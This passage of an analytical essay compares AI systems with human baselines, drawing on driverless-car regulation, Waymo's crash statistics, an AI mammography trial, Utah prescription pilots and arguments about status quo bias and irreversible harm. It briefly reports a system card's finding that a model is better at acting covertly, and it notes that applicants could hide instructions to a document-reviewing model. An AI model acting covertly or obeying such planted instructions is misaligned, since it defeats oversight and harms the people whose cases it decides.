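For catastrophes that have never happened, the count is zero for both the system and its baseline, so a comparison also has to rely on argument. The argument can be short when little has changed. The September system card says that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat better than earlier models at acting covertly, but not by enough to raise the misalignment risk above the August assessment. Anthropic could make that comparison without repeating a 186-page analysis, but any mistake in the August rating carries over to the new model's rating.

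## Comparing an AI system with the people it replaces: driving and medicine

Self-driving cars and medical software have an obvious baseline, the people who do the work today. But those people vary widely in skill and care, so a regulator who wants a car to be as safe as a human driver still has to decide which drivers to compare it with.

### Which driver is the baseline

Suppose careful drivers cover 90 per cent of all miles and have two injury crashes per million miles. Drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover the other 10 per cent and have 20. The average is

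0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 injury crashes per million miles

A self-driving car can be safer than the average driver and still crash more often than a careful one. If its crash rate is 85 per cent lower than a drunk driver's but 50 per cent higher than a careful driver's, a drunk person who takes it instead of driving reduces their risk, while a careful driver who switches to it increases theirs. Such cars would reduce injuries if they replaced all kinds of driver equally, but increase them if they mostly replaced careful taxi drivers.

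Germany's ethics commission on automated driving said in its 2017 report that regulators should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm in total than human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks", now usually known as positive risk balance. The standard is relative, and its baseline is all human driving, including drunk driving. The commission accepted that some unavoidable risk would remain, but it also said that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them.

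In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for self-driving cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied to their consultation wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers overall, but they disagreed beyond that. Parliament set a standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act's section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer with the vehicles than without them.

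In the example, a car with three injury crashes per million miles could have a positive risk balance but would fail the careful-and-competent test, whose limit is two. The British condition about the roads as a whole is still needed, because a car as safe as a careful driver could increase total injuries if it drew passengers away from trains and buses.

"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human drivers, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains. A British driver whose driving falls below it commits the offence of careless driving. The benchmark describes how a person ought to drive but does not specify a crash rate. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

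### The British, UN and EU rules

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) contains the ten draft British principles, which cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought that matching a careful and competent driver was too low a standard for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined or could measure a higher one. The department kept the standard at "equivalent", partly because a stricter rule might delay cars that would make the roads safer.

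The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, crash figures become available only after the cars are in use, and the quality of the records varies between police forces. Inspectors would instead assess the vehicles' behaviour before authorisation. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers.

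That inference is weaker for a machine than for a person. A learner who passes a 40-minute driving test has also had at least 17 years to learn how children and dogs behave and how slippery ice is. A self-driving car can drive perfectly throughout an assessment and still misinterpret a rare scene later. The annual monitoring the Act requires is therefore an important check on the original decision.

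When a company uses data on human drivers, the draft says the data should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This is the right comparison for the standard, but official crash statistics cover all drivers. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full framework should follow by late 2027.

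A draft United Nations regulation uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". It also requires manufacturers to present a structured argument that the car is free of unreasonable risk. In June the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if the UN's member countries adopted it.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lets manufacturers propose their own acceptance criteria. As a guide, it suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, a figure based on accidents involving existing buses, lorries and cars. At 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Like aviation's limit, the EU figure is a fixed number derived from a human baseline.

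### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its crash figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, assuming the human figures are exact.

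| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |

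Waymo's researchers calculated human crash rates from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive. They counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash risk varies by district.

Police records also miss many crashes. The American road safety agency estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The researchers did not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

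The count of serious crashes has a different weakness because it depends on police reports, and Waymo lists a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Only three cases are confirmed, so three more would lower the reduction from 95 to 90 per cent.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes depends on the local human drivers as well as on its cars. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix. That is a reduction of 90 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Phoenix, although Waymo's rate is slightly lower in Phoenix.

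An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin was an exception, but Waymo's own figures for the city show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

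Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, so it does not directly test the British standard. This hardly matters when the reduction in injury crashes is 82 per cent, because even a driver with a fifth of the average rate would have slightly more of them than Waymo. It would matter a great deal for a company with a reduction of 20 per cent.

Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. In a 2022 study, its researchers simulated a small number of real fatal crashes from Arizona. The model driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

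The figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. At the American average, about three people would die in crashes over 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be only borderline evidence of fewer deaths. There has been at least one death, in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but a fair comparison has to include the crash because the human figures include crashes regardless of fault.

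Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped, so the national average is also a poor comparison for them. The fall in serious injuries does make fewer deaths likely, provided Waymo's serious crashes are no more deadly than human drivers'.

### A better average and a negligent crash

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that being safer than human drivers on average isn't enough. A driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend themselves by pointing to 30 years of safe driving. Koopman and the lawyer William Widen want courts to treat a computer driver the same way. If a reasonable human would have avoided the crash, the manufacturer would be responsible, however good its fleet's safety record is.

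Koopman also warns that an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. A fleet that prevented the deaths of 100 drunk drivers and killed 50 more pedestrians would have a positive risk balance, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

Machines can also crash in ways that people rarely do. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Most human drivers would have known that someone was under the car, but the robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

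Some dangerous driving behavior doesn't appear in injury statistics. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin. A careful and competent driver stops for them even when no child is crossing.

People who favour judging by the average driver reply that a prevented crash would also have had victims. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than average drivers would have had. If regulators had kept its cars off the road until they made no mistake that a human would avoid, many of those crashes would have happened.

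This is a good argument against a ban, but not against Koopman's point about responsibility. A regulator can license a fleet because of its average safety, and a court can still hold the company liable for each negligent crash. Human drivers are already judged in both ways, since their record affects their insurance premium but does not excuse a particular crash. The Department for Transport says the behavioural principles in the British draft could also help officials decide whether a car drove well enough in a particular collision, and whether to impose a penalty.

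A different reply is that a human standard is arbitrary for a machine. A court that applied it would blame the manufacturer for mistakes that only machines make, and would give it no credit for building a car that never falls asleep. This complaint is fair, but dropping the human standard would not always help the manufacturer. A car with sensors on every side can avoid some crashes that no human could, so a standard designed for machines might be stricter.

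Data can show whether a fleet transfers risk from one group of road users to another. Waymo's reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists suggest that its cars have not become safer at the expense of these groups. But rear-end collisions fell by only 48 per cent, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The British draft would require companies to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This is a sensible addition to a positive risk balance because it addresses unequal effects without requiring a car to avoid every crash.

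### A non-inferiority trial in breast screening

Medical researchers have a standard procedure, the non-inferiority trial, for showing that a new product is no worse than an old one. The Swedish trial MASAI used it to test AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

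Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The baseline was therefore two radiologists, and the new system was the program working with one or two.

Nobody knows on the day of screening which mammograms contain a cancer that the radiologists missed, so the researchers used interval cancers as the trial's outcome. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening that didn't find them, before the next screening or within two years.

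The next step was to set the margin before seeing any results. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group could be at most 20 per cent higher than in the other group:

rate with AI / rate without AI < 1.2

The researchers assigned 105,934 women at random to two groups and followed them for two years. After 19 exclusions, there were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the other. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.88.

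With so few cancers, the ratio could easily be due to chance. The standard error of its logarithm is about √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so the AI-supported reading passed.

The result depends on the upper end of the interval, because a non-inferiority trial starts by assuming that the new product is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. Finding "no significant difference" would not be enough. With a tenth as many women and cancers, the interval would have run from about 0.34 to 2.3, so the difference would not have been significant, but the AI could still have more than doubled the number of missed cancers.

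MASAI passed narrowly. If the two groups had had equal numbers of interval cancers, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. With a 10 per cent margin, it would have failed on its actual results. The choice of 20 per cent is therefore a judgement about how many extra missed cancers are acceptable in return for less work for radiologists. At the baseline rate of 1.76 per 1,000, that margin allows up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened.

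AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* overstates the evidence. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, but the confidence interval includes an 18 per cent increase. The trial showed that the AI was not much worse on this outcome, but not that it was better.

Screening found 80.5 per cent of all the cancers that came to light in the AI group, compared with 73.8 per cent in the other group, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. It correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups. According to an earlier report on the trial, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

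The gain in sensitivity calls for some caution. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening might have found some of the other 65. Others might never have made anyone ill, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment.

One general weakness of non-inferiority trials is that careless work can make the groups look alike and help the new product pass. For example, if radiologists had ignored the program, the AI group would have received something closer to ordinary screening. The sponsor of an ordinary trial has a reason to prevent careless work, because it tends to hide a real benefit.

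The value of this result also depends on how good the baseline is. Older randomised trials found that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer, so performing nearly as well as standard screening gives some assurance of benefit. If each later program only has to come within a margin of the one before it, performance can decline a little each time, making that benefit less certain.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit in Utah

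Utah lets companies test AI under temporary exemptions from its licensing rules. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot there in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, physicians review a 10 per cent sample each month, as well as every case with a side effect or an escalation to a doctor.

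To move to the next stage, the company must have 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months unless the state extends it. It also states that the exemption is not an endorsement and forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

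Requiring no serious adverse events is an absolute standard, though a weak one with so few patients. By the rule of three, finding no serious events in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per cent, and finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent. Such evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but it would be poor for heart drugs.

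Agreement with physicians is a relative standard, and interpreting it requires knowing how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians who saw the same patient would choose the same treatment only 85 per cent of the time, a score of 95 per cent could mean that the reviewers were deferring to the AI. If physicians nearly always agreed with each other, 95 per cent would mean that the AI made an unusual choice in one case out of 20. Two physicians review each case in the first stage, so Utah could measure how often they disagree with each other.

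The final stage would be slow to reveal a rare error. If the AI wrote one dangerous prescription a month and the patients reported no side effects, a 10 per cent sample would take ten months on average to include one of those prescriptions.

In January 2026, an earlier Utah pilot allowed an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. In Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the legal scholar Michelle Mello describes a similar schedule, in which physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

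Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that, in Doctronic's data from before the launch, its AI matched doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In about six or seven of every 100 cases, the AI would have renewed a prescription that the physician would not. The sample was small, and the state has begun an independent review.

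In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The standard of care is what a reasonably competent doctor would do, and is medicine's equivalent of the careful and competent driver standard on British roads. The argument defends the first phase well but gives little support to the third, in which physicians check only random samples.

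### When nobody has measured the old process

MASAI's researchers could wait two years to learn which cancers the radiologists had missed. In many jobs the right answer is unavailable, and MARIA, the framework by Chen and colleagues for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, lists four reasons. The answer may be unknowable, as when a judge keeps a defendant in jail and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. It may come late, as when a supplier's fraud emerges years after the supplier won a contract. It may take too much expert time to establish. Or the organisation may choose not to collect it, sometimes because staff resist having their own accuracy checked.

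MARIA uses three kinds of comparison when correct answers are unavailable. Evaluators can test whether each system gives the same result when a case is repeated or reworded. They can compare how capable and efficient the systems are, and how often their decisions agree. They can also have the systems compete in games, such as one in which each tries to change the other's decision.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds on the document reviewers described earlier, where a language model would replace one of two people. The model was slightly more sensitive to rewording than the people were. It also changed how often the organisation needed a third reviewer, and there were early signs that it might favour large suppliers. The new process was faster, but an applicant could now hide instructions to the model in a document. These warnings were useful, and the organisation did not need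 to know any right answers to get them.

MARIA's comparisons don't show whether the new process makes better decisions. MARIA also assumes that the old process's risk is tolerable and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms the existing safeguards. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to 200 synthetic tender documents. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2 percentage points lower between a human and an AI than between two humans, and the paper concludes that the new process is no worse. But 0.2 per cent of 200 documents is less than half a document. The similar conclusion in MASAI rested on data from more than 100,000 women, a non-inferiority margin and a confidence interval.

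Agreement does put a limit on how much worse the AI can be. Suppose each case has one right answer. When the AI and the human agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ only because of the cases in which they disagree. If D is the share of cases in which they disagree, then

|AI's error rate − human's error rate| ≤ D

If the AI and the human agree on 91 per cent of cases, the AI's error rate is at most nine percentage points higher or lower than the human's. This relative guarantee holds even when the correct answers are unknown, but nine points is too wide a margin for most medical uses.

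Chen and colleagues suggest saving expensive expert checks for high-risk cases in which the human and the AI disagree. If an organisation can afford to check every disagreement, it learns exactly how many more errors one made than the other. Suppose the two disagree in 900 out of 10,000 cases, and experts find that the AI was right in 500, the human in 300 and neither in 100. The AI then made 200 fewer errors than the human, and the experts checked only 9 per cent of the cases.

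The other 9,100 cases could still contain any number of shared errors. These are especially likely if the AI learned from the organisation's past decisions, which is why MARIA assumes that it did not. If both were wrong in 50 of these cases, the AI's total error rate is 4.5 per cent. If both were wrong in 3,000, it is 34 per cent. The AI makes 200 fewer errors than the human either way, so a relative standard would approve it in both situations. Checking a random sample of 300 of the agreed cases would be enough to distinguish the two, and would also give the organisation its first estimate of how often its own staff are wrong.

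## Whether matching a harmful status quo makes a system acceptable

A relative standard would accept the AI in the last example, which gets 34 per cent of cases wrong, because the staff get 36 per cent wrong. The reasoning behind that verdict has three steps:

1. Society accepts the present level of risk.
2. The new system is no worse.
3. So the new system is acceptable.

*Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists ten errors that are common in public debates about risk, and one of them, the "sheer size fallacy", closely resembles this argument. It is the reasoning that if people accept risk X, and Y is a smaller risk than X, they should also accept Y. The fallacy covers any two risks, such as skiing and living near a chemical plant, and a skier can still object to the plant. The argument for a replacement system is better, because anyone who rejects the new system keeps the old risk, but it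 still has a weakness at every step.

### Tolerated and acceptable

The engineer Chauncey Starr gave the best-known defence of the first step in 1969. He suggested that society finds a rough balance between a technology's benefits and dangers by trial and error, so accident statistics show how much risk people find acceptable. Starr estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used that figure as a criterion for nuclear power. He also concluded that the risks people accept voluntarily, such as skiing, are about 1,000 times as large as the risks they accept when others impose them.

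Starr's method relies on what people do, which is often better evidence than what they say in a survey. It also spares regulators from inventing an acceptable level of risk. But it assumes that people knew the risks, had alternatives and could influence the outcome. For example, a family may live next to a busy road because they couldn't afford a house elsewhere.

Fischhoff and colleagues argued in *Acceptable risk* (1981) that people accept options, not risks. Each option has a price, benefits and a level of danger, and people choose it because it is better overall than the alternatives. Someone who drives to work accepts commuting by car, including its risk of death, because the bus takes two hours. If a fast train opens, the same risk may no longer be worth taking. Past tolerance of a risk therefore doesn't show that people would accept it in a different option today.

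*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, reports 3.35 road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 1976 and 1.20 in 2024. Starr's method would have put the acceptable risk of driving almost three times as high in 1976 as in 2024. But Americans in 1976 were only putting up with the cars, roads and laws they had, and they later changed all three.

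This objection also affects absolute standards. If acceptability is a property of options, no single number T is the acceptable level of risk for every technology. Fischhoff noted in a later article that the US Environmental Protection Agency had found no fixed level acceptable in all cases. A regulator can still set a limit for one kind of product after looking at its benefits and alternatives. That limit reflects a judgement about those options, so the regulator has to revisit it when the options change.

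### People who lose when the average improves

The second step, that the new system is no worse, usually rests on an average. Suppose a technology seriously injures 10 people in every 10,000 each year. A new version lowers that rate to 5 for 90 per cent of the population and raises it to 30 for the other 10 per cent. The new average is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5

In a town of 100,000 people, injuries fall from 100 a year to 75, with 45 fewer among the majority and 20 more among the minority.

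Self-driving cars could produce such a result without anyone intending it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a car travelling between a large truck and a small car. To maximise overall safety, it would keep closer to the small car, because a collision with it would probably be less severe. The people in the small car then bear more of the risk. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) cites, shares Koopman's concern about such transfers of risk. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore recommends that targets take into account how risk is distributed as well as a national death rate.

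Whether the extra injuries are a decisive objection depends partly on what people know beforehand. If nobody can tell who will be in the unlucky 10 per cent, everyone's expected risk falls from 10 to 7.5, so everyone has a selfish reason to accept the new version. If the 10 per cent are cyclists, however, they know that the new version will triple their risk while making other people safer.

The legal scholar Gregory Keating objects to adding up gains and losses in this way. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018), he argues that the distinctions among persons disappear when the aim is to maximize total welfare. He defends two stricter standards found in American law. The safety standard requires a company to remove every significant risk, and the feasibility standard requires it to reduce a significant risk as far as it can without destroying the activity that causes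 it.

Research ethics committees also ask whether the risk to each patient in a clinical trial is worth taking for that patient, and a large benefit to others isn't enough to justify that risk. But a rule that nobody may ever be made worse off would be too strict for public policy. Even a new traffic light sends some cars down another street, where they may hit someone who would otherwise have been safe.

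Airbags save lives on average, but they have also killed people. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people in the United States by the start of 2009, and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. Many of those killed were children or people sitting too close to the airbag. Manufacturers kept the airbags and changed the design. The average benefit justified keeping airbags in cars, and the deaths justified ending sales of the early versions once better ones existed. A regulator can address harm to particular groups by setting a limit for each group as well as for the average. With a limit of 15 injuries per 10,000 for any group, the technology in the example would fail until its makers had brought the 30 down to that limit.

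### Many copies of the same mistake

An average can also hide a change in how harm is spread over time. Suppose 100 benefits offices each serve 1,000 people, and each office has a 1 per cent chance each year of misreading a new rule and wrongly stopping payments to everyone it serves. On average, 1,000 people a year lose their income. If the offices make their mistakes independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million.

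Now all 100 offices adopt the same AI system, which also has a 1 per cent chance a year of misreading a rule. The expected number of people affected is still 1,000 a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no one is affected, and in the other year 100,000 people lose their payments at once.

| | Independent offices | One shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number affected per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
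| Chance that ten or more offices fail in a year | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Number affected in the worst plausible year | A few thousand | 100,000 |

The shared failure would probably do more damage, because food banks, appeal tribunals and neighbouring offices can cope with 1,000 people in trouble but not with 100,000. If harm grows faster than the number of people affected, the AI system is worse even though its error rate is the same, and comparing averages would not show the difference.

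Shared software also has an advantage, because a mistake that appears in every office at once is hard to miss and one correction fixes every copy. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company could change the software of the whole fleet, but no single change can correct every careless human driver. So correlated failure is a good reason to limit how many places adopt a system at the same time and to keep a way of switching it off, but not a reason to prefer human error in general.

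Correlated failures are also hard to test for. The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If the danger is a faulty update that affects every car, a large fleet that has driven for five years provides only five years of evidence about that danger, however many miles the cars have covered. Five years without such a failure show only that its probability is below about 45 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence.

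Some harms, such as a cyberattack that takes control of every self-driving car in a city, have no counterpart in the old system. If an analyst lists only the harms found in the records of human drivers, the cars may appear no worse than those drivers because the list leaves out the new danger.

### When a safer option costs little

Even if the first two steps are true, the third doesn't follow from them. If the only choices are the old system and a new one that is no worse, there is no safety reason to keep the old one. That makes the new system the better choice of the two, but not necessarily an acceptable one, because there may be a third choice.

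Suppose the benefits office can replace its staff, who make 40 errors per 10,000 cases, with an AI that makes 35. For another £20,000, a person could check the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest, reducing the errors to 15. The AI passes a "no worse" rule with or without the check. But the check would prevent 20 errors for £1,000 each, which is cheap if a serious error leaves a family without money for rent. Britain's ALARP principle would require the check because its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

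A manager might reply that 40 errors were good enough before, so 35 must be good enough now. In *The Reversal Test*, philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) propose a way to test this kind of reply for status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. One study they cite asked Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had reliable power, 60.2 per cent wanted to keep their combination, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable one. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent wanted to keep it, and 5.8 per cent preferred the reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups happened to receive what suited them best.

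The reversal test applies when someone thinks changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. *The reversal test*, an entry in an online reference work, quotes the instruction to "consider a change to the same parameter in the opposite direction". If that also seems bad, the person has to explain why the present value is the best. *Reversal test* quotes the rationale that very few of the many values a quantity can take can be optimal, even locally.

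At the benefits office, the quantity is the number of errors the office tolerates to save money. The manager won't pay £20,000 to prevent 20 errors. If the manager also wouldn't accept 20 more errors to save £20,000, then the manager treats avoiding an error as worth less than £1,000 when it means spending money and more than £1,000 when it means giving up a saving, and needs a reason for the difference.

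There may be a good reason to accept 40 errors. The remaining errors might be less serious than the others, or retraining staff might cost more than the check itself. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give such a reason. But a manager who gives one is arguing from costs and consequences, and no longer needs the claim that society accepts 40 errors.

Someone can always imagine a safer system, so a rule that requires the safest conceivable one would block every system. The rule has to be limited to options available without unreasonable expense, effort or harm, including the harm people suffer during a delay.

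### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

The best argument for a relative standard rests on that last point. It holds that if the status quo is terrible, improving on it is urgent, so it doesn't depend on the present level of risk being acceptable. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* calls human driving a "mass-casualty system we have normalized", and concludes that critics should compare driverless cars with that system before condemning them.

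Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy of allowing self-driving cars on sale once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Waiting did not reduce long-term deaths in any of the conditions they explored, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, the 10 per cent policy saved more lives "in nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

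*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the research institute RAND, describes two of 500 scenarios for introducing self-driving cars. In the first, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, account for 80 per cent of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, reaching 80 per cent of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

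A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 Americans every year, and the share of miles driven by self-driving cars grows in a straight line. The number of lives saved in a year is

40,000 × share of miles × reduction in risk

The approximate totals by 2070 below use the dates and shares from RAND's two scenarios. They are lower than RAND's totals because RAND assumed people would drive more.

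| Policy | Lives saved, 2020–2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, improving to 90% by 2035 | 840,000 |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 96,000 |

Early release saves far more lives than waiting if the cars keep improving, but far fewer if they don't. Only about 7 per cent of the lives saved in the first row are saved before 2035, while the cars are still imperfect. Nearly all the benefit comes from having safe cars in wide use sooner. The argument therefore supports a "slightly better than human" threshold only for a technology that keeps improving after release. A regulator who used the same reasoning to approve a product that doesn't improve could get the outcome in the third row.

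Kalra and Groves assumed that automated cars learn mostly by driving, so delaying their deployment also delays their improvement. They also considered a case in which the cars improve rapidly without widespread deployment. Deaths might then be comparable whether the cars were deployed early or delayed, but they thought this case implausible. The model can't show which assumption is right because, according to its documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, it doesn't predict how fast the cars will spread or improve, and the user supplies those figures.

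Neither scenario has happened. Cars slightly safer than human drivers did not go on sale in large numbers in 2020. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo had opened its taxis to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average drivers after 271 million driverless miles, which is less than a hundredth of one per cent of what Americans drive in a year. So one company's cars became much safer than average drivers, at least on the city streets it serves, with very little deployment. This is close to the case that Kalra and Groves thought implausible, and it weakens their claim that requiring cars to be much safer would have led to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

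Waiting can still do harm. Waymo's cars learned on public roads, and a regulator who had demanded proof of near-perfection before the first driverless trip might have prevented that. Scanlon and colleagues put American road deaths in 2024 at 39,345, or about 108 a day, and cars that could prevent most of these deaths would save more people the sooner they spread. But Waymo's history shows that there were more options in 2017 than selling early or selling late. An operator can run a small fleet in a few cities, which it can recall, and gain experience while exposing few people to the cars' mistakes.

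RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had been an engineer on Google's driverless car project and was running a robotics start-up at the time. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work. The disclosure is relevant, but anyone can change the model's inputs.

### Harms that nobody can reverse

Kalra and Groves's argument works for cars partly because mistakes are limited and people can correct them. Suppose self-driving cars covered 2 per cent of American miles and turned out to be 10 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, when everyone had expected them to be safer. They would cause about 80 extra deaths a year until somebody noticed and took them off the road. Those deaths could not be undone, but the next version of the software would be better as a result.

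Some harms would leave no such opportunity. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and nobody could undo an engineered pandemic after learning which safeguard had failed. Delay may still cost lives in these cases, so the calculation needs both terms. Suppose a system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but its release has a probability p of leading to a catastrophe that kills 100 million people. If another year of testing would halve p, then

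lives lost by waiting = 1,000

lives saved by waiting = ½ × p × 100,000,000

Waiting is better if p is above one in 50,000. If p is one in a million, waiting saves 50 lives on average but loses 1,000.

The form of the argument carries over, but its conclusion now depends on a probability that nobody can measure nearly as precisely. A crash record can show that a car is 10 per cent safer than a driver, but an estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened is only as good as the argument behind it. The benefit of learning also shrinks, because a developer can't learn by trial and error from an event that must not happen even once. Someone who wants to release such a system early has to show that its worst failures are recoverable or that further testing would teach nothing, because the number of lives it would save each year isn't enough to justify the release.

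### How much safer people want machines to be

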